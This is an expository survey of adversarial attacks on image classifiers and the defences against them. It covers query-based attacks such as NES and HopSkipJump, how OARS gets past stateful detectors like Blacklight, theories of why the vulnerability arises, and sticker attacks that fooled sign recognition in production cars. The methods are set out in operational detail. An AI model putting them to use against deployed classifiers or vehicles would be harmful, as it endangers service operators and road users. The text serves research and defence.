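If the service returns scores as well as a label, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and watching the scores. Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the attacker wants to lower the margin, which is the true class's score minus the next highest score. The margin starts at 0.40. The attacker raises both pixels by 0.01 and the margin becomes 0.41, a slope of 1 in the direction (1, 1). Starting again from the original picture, they raise the first pixel by 0.01 and lower the second by 0.01, and the margin becomes 0.43, a slope of 3 in the direction (1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (1, 1) and (3, −3),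 and the average of these is the gradient, (2, −1). To lower the margin, the attacker should darken the first pixel and brighten the second.

For a full-sized picture, attackers use random directions. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual estimate:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

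Here $f$ is the margin, $\mu$ is a small step and $u_1,\dots,u_m$ are random directions. The NES attack (from "natural evolution strategies") repeatedly makes such an estimate and takes a PGD step along it. A rough estimate from far fewer than 3,072 directions is enough to make progress on a CIFAR-10 photograph. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that NES typically needs only about 900 queries in total to make an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier output a chosen label.

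Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, picks a random square in the picture, shifts the values inside it by the maximum allowed amount, and keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the other classes shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search continues. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the target classified correctly, with 2,500 queries per picture and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, about 13 brightness steps. It reduced accuracy to 1.6%, 3.1% and 15.1% on three recent networks.

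A service can withhold the scores and return only labels. Small changes to a picture then usually have no visible effect, except near a decision boundary, where they may flip the label. Label-only attacks therefore work along the boundary. The Boundary Attack starts with a picture that the classifier already labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of another object, and gradually moves it towards the original. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes how the attack alternates between a random step at right angles to the line from the current picture to the original and a small step towards the original. The attack keeps a step only if the label still differs from the original's, so the picture moves along the boundary to a point near the original.

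HopSkipJump makes better use of each label. It first finds a point on the boundary by binary search between the current picture and the original. It then sends the service random points near that one, scoring each +1 if it gets the wrong label and −1 if it doesn't. The average of the random directions, weighted by these scores, points roughly away from the true class. The attack takes a long step in that direction, halves the step until the resulting picture gets the wrong label, and then repeats from the binary search.

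Feng and colleagues ran all four attacks on CIFAR-10 and let them change each image by at most 0.05, measured in L-infinity for the attacks that use scores and in a normalised L2 distance for the others. The table gives the average number of queries per success, excluding about 50 that they used to identify the service's defence.

| Attack | Answers used | Goal | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | scores | any wrong label | about 20 |
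| NES | scores | a chosen label | about 810 |
| Boundary Attack | labels | any wrong label | about 630 |
| HopSkipJump | labels | a chosen label | about 1,010 |

The number of queries depends heavily on what the attacker wants. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the attacker had to produce a chosen label without seeing any scores, within an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average. NES took 325,200, because it had to estimate each score by sending many nearby pictures and counting their labels. Feng and colleagues give the usual price of commercial services as $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so the Boundary Attack would cost roughly $15 to $22 and NES $325 to $490.

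### Keeping a record of queries

Lowd and Meek left open how long a spammer could send test messages before someone noticed. Chen and colleagues studied the same question for image classifiers. They proposed stateful detection, in which the service stores past queries and looks for runs of near-duplicates, because detectors that judge each input on its own had mostly failed.

Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a separate record for each account. A small neural network converts every picture into 256 numbers and is trained so that a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened copies end up close together. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest neighbours in the account's record and averages their distances from the query. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's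 training pictures if users sent them in random order.

Both attacks eventually succeeded despite the detector, but it flagged the Boundary Attack an average of 288 times per adversarial example and NES 6,377 times. Both figures work out to one detection every 51 queries, almost the fastest possible for a detector that needs 50 neighbours. The main burden on the attacker is therefore the number of accounts needed.

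Chen and colleagues then attacked their own detector with query blinding, in which the attacker rotates, shifts or otherwise transforms every query so that successive pictures look less alike. NES still triggered at least 100 detections per adversarial example, whichever transformation they used. They acknowledged that the detector has no defence against transfer attacks. It also relies on accounts being expensive, which Feng and colleagues considered a weak assumption. In their tests, an attacker who would accept any wrong label needed an average of two accounts with Square Attack and 14 with the Boundary Attack.

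In 2022, Li, Shan and colleagues introduced Blacklight, which does not depend on accounts. It keeps one record for all users and rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. It first rounds pixel values into bins 50 steps wide, so that values of 120 and 128 become the same. It then slides a window of 20 or 50 values along the picture and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the values at each position. It keeps 50 hashes per picture and rejects a query if at least half of them match those of a stored picture. Comparing hashes is fast enough for a busy service, which would clear the record about once a day. The designers estimate that an attacker who waited for the record to clear each time would need about three years for the quickest successful attack.

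Feng and colleagues confirmed that Blacklight stopped ordinary attacks. Six query attacks had a 0% success rate on three collections of photographs. When the attacks used query blinding, Square Attack succeeded on 14% to 33% of photographs, and none of the others succeeded on more than 1%.

### Using the rejections

Feng and colleagues found that rejecting queries has a weakness, because the attacker can learn something about the detector from each rejection. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), modifies an existing attack in two ways. First, it runs a binary search for the smallest change that usually gets past the detector. For instance, if the service rejects most copies of a picture with a little noise added and accepts most copies with a lot, OARS tries an amount halfway between, and continues until it finds the least noise that keeps rejections below a set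 rate. The attack then uses noise of that size to estimate gradients. OARS adjusts the length of each step and the fineness of the search for the boundary in the same way. Second, if the service still rejects a query, OARS draws a replacement.

On CIFAR-10, with 100 pictures per attack, success against Blacklight rose from 0% to 99% for NES, 98% for the Boundary Attack, 93% for Square Attack and 82% for HopSkipJump. On ImageNet, success reached 100% for NES but only 50% for HopSkipJump and 38% for the Boundary Attack. Feng and colleagues summarise their results as a rise from almost 0% to almost 100%, which is true of the best attack on each of the four detectors they tested but not of every attack. NES needed 1,540 queries on CIFAR-10 to evade detection, compared with about 900 when there was no defence. The largest added cost was only about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

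An operator could hide rejections, but the service would still have to return something. Random labels are a poor choice, since a user could get a wrong label just by sending the same picture twice. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, built a service that answers suspicious queries with the second most likely class. They used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to set how close a query must be to earlier attack queries to count as suspicious. When they trained this defence against OARS, HopSkipJump succeeded on 5% to 7% of CIFAR-10 pictures within 5,000 queries. When they trained it against a different attack, HopSkipJump with OARS succeeded on 50% to 65%. Accuracy on legitimate queries fell by only about 0.1 percentage points.

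They trained attacks in the same way, and these attacks did not need to know which queries the service had rejected. Their version of HopSkipJump succeeded against Blacklight on 78% of pictures, compared with 50% for OARS. Another label-only attack succeeded on 98%, compared with 1% with OARS, although OARS was at a disadvantage here because it was designed to use explicit rejections. The researchers also trained attacks against a frozen version of their own defence, and the best succeeded on 30% of CIFAR-10 pictures. A fixed defence of this kind seems to work mainly against the attack it trained on.

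### The cost to honest users

A stricter detector catches more attackers but also flags more honest users. Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by lowering the fraction of hashes that had to match from half to 30%. The share of honest users' pictures it flagged rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every OARS attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

Hooda and colleagues proved that detectors of this general kind face such a trade-off. Suppose a detector compares the features of two pictures and flags them if the distance between the features is at most $\tau$. Suppose also that the distance between features is always between $K_L$ and $K_U$ times the distance between the pictures themselves. An attacker adds random noise $\delta$ to a picture. To flag the result, the detector needs a $\tau$ large enough to cover the noise. To leave honest users alone, it needs a $\tau$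 small enough that two unrelated pictures rarely fall within it. Combining the two conditions gives a limit on the detection rate $\alpha_{det}$ for a given false positive rate $\alpha_{fp}$:

$$\alpha_{det}\;\le\;\Pr\!\left[\;\|\delta\|\;\le\;\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{fp}}\right]$$

where $M$ is the average distance between two honest pictures. If the operator lowers the false positive rate, the right-hand side shrinks, and so does the highest possible detection rate. Noisier queries lower it too.

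The theorem establishes the direction of the trade-off, but its limit is too loose to use for setting a threshold. When false positives are rare, the limit starts to matter only once the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures, which is more than an attacker would ever need. In measurements on ImageNet, the trade-off appeared at much lower noise. Both Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, lost much of their ability to separate attackers from honest users once the noise had a standard deviation above 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1. Noisier queries also hinder the attacker, because gradients estimated from widely spaced points are less accurate and raise the loss more slowly.

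Unrelated photographs are also an easier test for a detector than real traffic, because many honest users send near-duplicates. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tested Blacklight on sequences of stills from fixed cameras, in which the background hardly changes. At its default settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 of 100 in the ImageNet test.

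Lee and colleagues distinguish attacks from camera stills by how the classifier's scores change over time. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the score of the original class tends to drift, while the scores of camera stills vary without a trend. Their system first collects similar queries, using wider bins than Blacklight's and a secret random offset that makes the bin edges hard to find. It then checks the scores for correlation over time with a standard statistical test, and raises an alarm only if the test is positive. On mixed streams of attacks, photographs and camera stills from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it caught all the attack queries, to two decimal places. Its average false positive rate was 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight.

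They also report that the system withstands OARS, with no successes in 50,000 queries for either HopSkipJump or the Boundary Attack. The evidence is weak. They tested 20 pictures from each dataset, and 20 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Their version of OARS also scored 0% against ordinary Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reached 82% and 98% with the same two attacks, so it was probably weaker. They also ran it only against the part of the system that collects similar queries. The complete system is easier to evade, because an attacker can also escape by making the scores look uncorrelated.

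### Distorting the scores

A service can also make its answers less useful to an attacker without keeping any record. The simplest way is to add random noise, but Javeri and colleagues point out that an attacker can average the noise away by sending more queries. A 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) instead changes the scores systematically and leaves the top label alone. In its simplest form it divides the range of margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the order within each:

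$$\text{reported margin}=2\lfloor L/\tau\rfloor\,\tau+\tau-L$$

where $L$ is the true margin. With $\tau=6$, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who has just reduced the margin from 5 to 4 therefore thinks that the change made things worse and discards it.

An attacker's obvious response is to keep the changes that seem to make the attack worse. Fu and colleagues programmed Square Attack to reverse its direction whenever it stopped making progress. With AAA, the three ImageNet networks had kept accuracies of 73.4%, 79.9% and 91.9% against the ordinary attack, but they kept 22.2%, 17.5% and 40.6% against the reversing one. AAA's designers had introduced a smoother version to resist this tactic, but its accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5% on one of the networks.

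Fu and colleagues' own defence, Dashed Line Defense, divides each interval into thin strips. The reported margin rises with the true margin in half of the strips and falls as the true margin rises in the other half. An attacker who follows the lowest reported value soon reaches a strip where lowering the true margin further raises the reported one, and reversing direction leads to the same problem from the other side. The most effective attack they tried on it was simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that looks worse, but does so less often as the search goes on. Accuracy under this attack was 60.9%, 66.3% and 81.4%.

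However, simulated annealing is a weak attack. On the same networks without the defence, it left accuracies of 58.1%, 61.5% and 78.0%, only three to five points lower, whereas the ordinary Square Attack had reduced accuracy on two of them to almost zero. Much of the defence's result may be due to the lack of a good attack designed for it. The defence also distorts the gap between the top two scores by up to 6, which matters to any customer who uses the scores to decide when to trust a label.

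For each query, Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense looks for probabilities that keep the same top class, stay close to the true probabilities, and make the gradient an attacker would estimate point as far as possible from the real one. It always gives the same response to a given picture, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query and averaging the responses. Javeri and colleagues report that the defence resists several adaptive attacks with no loss of clean accuracy. But neither their defence nor Fu and colleagues' changes the label, so an attacker can ignore the scores and use the Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump, which took about 1,000 queries or fewer in Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

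## Why do small changes fool accurate classifiers?

Small, computed changes to an image fool nearly every classifier trained in the standard way, and changes computed on one network often fool another. Researchers still disagree about why. Some attribute it to the networks' near-linear arithmetic, and others to the training data or a shortage of it, to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, or to the way networks store what they learn.

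### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly in thousands of dimensions, so many tiny changes add up, as in the earlier example with 3,072 weights. The success of FGSM supports this explanation, because the attack treats the network as linear.

However, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that the linearity theory does not easily explain why PGD, which takes many small steps, is so much stronger than FGSM, which takes one large step. If networks were close to linear within the perturbation budget, the two attacks would do about as much damage. Linearity also doesn't explain why networks respond to directions that people ignore. Even a linear classifier would be hard to fool if it relied only on large, visible differences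 between the classes.

### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks respond to those directions because they carry real information about the class. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it meets the first condition below, and robust if it also meets the second, where $\delta$ is any change within the attacker's budget:

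$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Suppose a faint texture has a value of +0.02 in every photograph of a cat and −0.02 in every photograph of a dog. The texture identifies the animal perfectly, but an attacker who can change its value by 0.03 can reverse its sign. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it encourages the network to use the texture.

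Ilyas and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 training set and an ordinary classifier to test whether such patterns exist in real photographs. For each photograph, they picked a target class, computed a small change that made the classifier choose that class, and relabelled the altered photograph as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with obvious cats labelled as dogs or ships. The researchers then trained a new classifier on only the altered photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

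The experiment had two versions. One picked the target class at random for each photograph, and the other chose it based on the original class, so that, for example, every cat was given the target "dog". Both versions were also repeated on a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
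| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the fixed version, a classifier that learned what cats visibly look like would have learned to call them dogs, and so would have misclassified them in the test. The 43.7% therefore has to come from the small changes, which must contain patterns that also predict the class in untouched photographs.

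The same patterns could explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed version. The kinds that scored higher on untouched photographs were also fooled more often by transferred attacks. In a separate experiment, they rebuilt the training photographs to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on the rebuilt set produced a classifier with good robust accuracy, so changing the data alone can make a classifier much more robust.

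The published objections are mostly about the result's scope. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are errors specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that predictive patterns are one cause. Gabriel Goh showed that a little of the accuracy in the random version of the experiment comes from visible features that correlate with the new labels. This does not affect the fixed version, where visible features point to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) notes that the patterns came from supervised models (trained on labelled examples), so the experiment does not show whether they would help a model trained in another way.

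The patterns may also make more sense to people than they appear to. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are entangled with features that people find meaningful. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at rates well above chance.

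### Too few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a classifier can need far more training data to be robust than to be accurate. In their simplest model, the average inputs of the two classes are negatives of each other, and each example is its class's average plus random noise.

Suppose each input has 3,072 values, each class has an average of +1 or −1 for each value, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.7. A linear classifier can use a single training example as its weights. Those weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out on a new input, and the classifier misclassifies fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs. An attacker can choose the direction of each change to match the sign of its weight, so that the effects of the noisy weights add up instead of cancelling. Changing every value by 1/3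 is then enough to reduce accuracy to about 50%. Averaging the weights over ten examples reduces their noise by a factor of about three, and the same attack almost never succeeds.

Schmidt and colleagues found that one training example is enough for accuracy in this model, but robustness requires a number of examples that grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. No learning algorithm can do much better. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 showed a similar gap in practice. Under attack, the network classified its training photographs almost perfectly but got only 47% of test photographs right. On MNIST the gap was small. A classifier can undo most changes to MNIST's black-and-white digits by rounding each pixel, and the researchers proved in a second model, with two-valued inputs, that this rounding removes the need for extra data.

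Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a much worse case. For a training set of 50,000 examples, each input has 23 values. The first 22 are +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule determines the label from them. The last value is tiny, and its sign always matches the label. A classifier that uses only the last value is always right, but an attacker can set that value to zero. A robust classifier has to learn the label for each of the 4.2 million combinations of the first 22 values, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Robust accuracy is therefore below 51% on average, whatever the learning algorithm.

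Real photographs are less arbitrary than this, but Prach and Lampert found something similar in CIFAR-10. They split the photographs into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the photographs vary along each. Removing the 512 strongest components leaves only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. The 16 strongest components contain 72% of the variation, but a network trained on them alone reached only 43%. Much of the information that separates the classes is therefore in components that vary so little that a small change to the image can overwrite them.

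They also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which they could prove that no change within an L2 budget of 0.14 would cause an error. Each doubling of the training data added about 5 percentage points, while more computing helped much less. The networks were large enough to fit the training set robustly. At that rate, raising certified accuracy from 62%, about the best Prach and Lampert report for one design, to 92% would take 64 times as much data, or 3.2 million images. The real figure would be higher, because the gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

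More training data does not automatically make a classifier robust. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves that in certain tasks ordinary training leaves robust accuracy near zero even with unlimited examples. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that extra data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models. Both results are consistent with Schmidt and colleagues, who showed the minimum amount of data that robustness requires but not that every training method will make good use of it. The extra data may not need labels, however. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust risk into ordinary errors and instability, which is how often a small change alters the output. A developer can measure and reduce instability without knowing the correct label.

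### Limits from geometry

In many dimensions, almost every point in a large region is close to the region's edge. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used this fact to prove that some classification problems have no robust solution. They consider all possible images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of them. For a random image from that class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or that a change of L2 length $\varepsilon$ would make it do so, is at least

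$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where $U$ is the highest density of the class, which equals 1 if its images are spread evenly over the whole space. In that case, 99.97% of images are vulnerable at a budget of 1, whatever the classifier.

Real classes are spread unevenly. Suppose the images of a class use only half the range of each of 3,072 values. Then $U$ is at least $2^{3072}$, and the formula gives no guarantee until the budget reaches about 18, compared with the usual 0.5. Photographs are far more concentrated than in this example. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

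Attempts to measure the limit on real data also suggest plenty of room for improvement. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that geometry is not the sole cause of vulnerability. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated that geometry would allow a robust accuracy above 93.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though it did not show that anyone could learn such a classifier. Dimension still seems to matter. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that smaller changes per pixel were enough to fool classifiers at higher resolutions, even though real images violate the assumptions of the theorems. The paper leaves open whether the cause is geometry, the images or the networks.

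Salvatore and colleagues attribute the problem to the network instead. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned at least 90% confidence to a class such as "cat". For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. If the region a network classifies as "cat" extends in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, down to about 250 for the most robust. This is a correlation, and robust training could lower the regions' dimension as a side effect.

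### Features that share neurons

Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by storing each feature as a direction and letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs because they activate few features at once, but an attacker can design an input that activates many.

Suppose a network represents five classes in two dimensions, giving each class an arrow and spacing the arrows 72 degrees apart. An image has evidence of 1 for class A and none for the others. The attacker lowers A to 0.7 and raises B and C to 0.3 each, so A still has the most evidence. The network scales each arrow by its evidence, adds them up, and measures how far the result points towards each class. Because C's arrow points partly towards B and away from A, the network scores B at 0.61 and A at 0.55. If each class had its own dimension, A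 would have scored 0.7 and B 0.3.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks of this kind. They found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when the network had as many dimensions as classes. When they forced features to overlap, the changes PGD made closely matched the direction predicted from the overlap. Whether attacks transferred between two networks depended on how similarly the networks had arranged their features. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the arrangements were arbitrary, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

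The pattern was weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues compressed a CIFAR-10 network's final representation into two dimensions. The overlap between classes then predicted the side effects of an attack with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only cause.

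*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that superposition, the overlap of features inside a network, may be the main reason small changes fool classifiers. In small toy networks, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence for full-sized image networks is indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate overlapping features, worked better on robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less overlap. Nobody has a way to remove superposition from a large network and test whether that also removes the vulnerability.

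### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different stages of building a classifier. Faint predictive patterns are in the data, the need for more examples arises in training, and superposition concerns how the trained network stores what it learned. The claim that geometry makes adversarial examples inevitable is harder to reconcile with the rest. If it were true, no classifier could be both accurate and robust, but people are both on most photographs.

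The predictive-pattern and superposition accounts differ on what an attack adds to the image. According to Ilyas and colleagues, an attack that makes a classifier label a cat as a dog adds faint but genuine evidence of a dog. In the superposition account, it can add traces of unrelated features whose directions overlap with that of "dog". Gorton and Lewis argue that a new network could also learn from such mixtures, so the relabelling experiment does not show which account is right. A better test would use a network that stores the same features without overlap. If the superposition account is right, the vulnerability should disappear, but if Ilyas and colleagues are right, it should remain as long as the network uses the faint patterns. It did disappear in Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, but their artificial data contained no faint patterns.

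The accounts also suggest different remedies. If faint patterns are the cause, developers have to stop networks from using them, which would probably reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that adversarial training stops a two-layer network from using such patterns in artificial data. If the cause is too little data, developers need many more images. If the cause is superposition, networks need more room for each feature, and weight decay, a common training technique that keeps parameters small, may do harm. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced a network's representation from 29 effective dimensions to 6 and made attacks follow the overlap between classes more closely.

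Ordinary training can also produce some robustness if it continues long enough. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) observed this in several kinds of network, well after test accuracy had stopped improving. The training data had not changed, so it cannot fully explain why the networks were vulnerable earlier. But the perturbations tested were small, with a limit of 0.03 on MNIST, a tenth of the usual one.

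### Robust classifiers and human categories

Robust classifiers might sort images as people do if they ignore the patterns that people cannot see. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two classifiers confidently placed in different classes, such as lion and race car. Ten people then chose between the two classes for each picture.

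Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 49% to 51% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The average across the four classifiers had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with whatever a person chooses. But one classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, and none did. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier with human-like categories would have reached about 86%.

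Seventeen other robust classifiers, which had played no part in making the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not agree with people more often. The study included no ordinary classifiers, so it does not show whether adversarial training brings categories closer to human ones. In earlier work on small images, people mostly sided with the robust classifier when it disagreed with an ordinary one. But adversarial training keeps the label constant only within a small distance of each training photograph, and these pictures were not confined to that range.

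## Do the attacks work on road signs and real cars?

Most of the attacks described so far change the pixel values in an image file. An attacker targeting a car can usually change only an object in front of its camera, such as a road sign, and cannot control the camera's distance or the lighting. Researchers have fooled their own sign classifiers this way since 2017. Most published attacks failed when a later team tried them on production cars, but a newer method, which makes a car detect a sign where there is none, worked almost every time on two commercial car models.

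### What a printed attack must survive

As a car approaches a sign, its camera captures the sign from a different distance and angle in every frame, in whatever light there is. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, point out further difficulties: the attacker cannot alter the background, a camera may not register very faint changes, and printers reproduce some colours badly.

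Distance alone can erase an attack. Suppose a sign fills 32 by 32 pixels when the car is close and 8 by 8 when it is farther away, so that each distant pixel averages 16 of the near ones. A fine checkerboard of changes, alternately 40 brightness steps up and 40 down, would cancel out in the distant view, while a solid block 40 steps darker would remain just as dark. Computing an attack only for the close view does nothing to favor solid blocks over fine patterns.

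The usual remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the same averaging over random transformations that lets an adversarial patch work in many positions. For a sign, the attacker varies the angle, size and brightness, and the search favours patterns that work from most viewpoints because they score better on average. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) drew 32 new transformations at every step, for a total of 96,000 different views over 3,000 steps. The resulting pattern is reliable only under conditions similar to the simulated ones. NVIDIA also recommends EOT for its traffic-light patch.

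Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs as well as simulated changes, because simulations may miss some physical effects. They looked for the sticker design $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\|M\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\Big[J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the sticker goes and 0 elsewhere. The first term keeps the change small. The non-printability score, NPS, is higher when the sticker's colours are further from those a printer can produce. The last term is the average loss for the label the attacker wants, $y^*$, over pictures $X^V$ of the sign taken from different distances and angles and in different light. The function $T_i$ turns and resizes the sticker to match the sign in picture $x_i$.

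### The stop-sign stickers

Eykholt and colleagues tested this method on two sign classifiers they had built. One recognised 17 kinds of US sign with 91% accuracy. The other recognised German signs, with US stop signs in place of the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The attack was white-box and involved no tampering with the classifiers' training, such as planting a backdoor.

The researchers covered a stop sign with a printed poster or put a few stickers on it. They photographed it from 15 fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. Then they filmed it with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of pictures classified as the speed limit sign the researchers had chosen.

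| Alteration | Classifier | Chosen label | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | US signs | speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | speed limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The US classifier labeled the unaltered stop sign correctly in every test picture, so the stickers caused the errors. But the researchers cropped the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly instead, the stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one.

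A car's software has to find a sign before it can label it, so it uses an object detector, a network that locates and labels objects in a whole scene. In 2017, Lu and colleagues published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), they had already argued that physical attacks were hard to carry out under realistic conditions, and other groups had replied with attacks that worked. Eykholt and colleagues then adapted their method to object detectors and fooled one called YOLO. This made the attack more realistic, but they did not test it on a car's own system.

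### Tests on cars in production

Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the car supplier Harman, ran an early test of this kind in 2019. They had no access to the car's software, so they computed altered speed limit signs on their own classifiers and relied on the attacks transferring to the car. To avoid printing hundreds of signs, they first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from various angles, and gave the photographs to a second classifier. About 100 candidates fooled it from more than 90% of the viewpoints where it recognised the original sign. The researchers printed some of these and drove a car past them on a test track at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour.

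Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The figure includes signs that the car misread as the chosen speed limit and signs that froze its recognition system for about a minute, but not signs that the car ignored. All the signs tested had already passed a demanding selection, so the 40% is a poor guide to how well an average adversarial sign would work. However, an attacker could make the same selection and needs only one sign that works.

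*The Translucent Patch* (2020) describes a cruder attack on a Tesla Model X, in which a plain red patch over the front camera stopped the car from detecting a stop sign. The patch required no optimisation, but the attacker needed physical access to the camera.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2024) is the broadest test. It tried published attacks, including the object-detector version of the stop-sign stickers, on four commercial car models, using stop signs and speed limit signs. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack and succeeded in all three runs in the other two, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6%.

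Both successes were on the same function of the same car. Two of the six attack set-ups hid a stop sign from it every time. The low average therefore understates the risk to that car's driver, and an attacker who knew the car's model could choose an attack that works on it.

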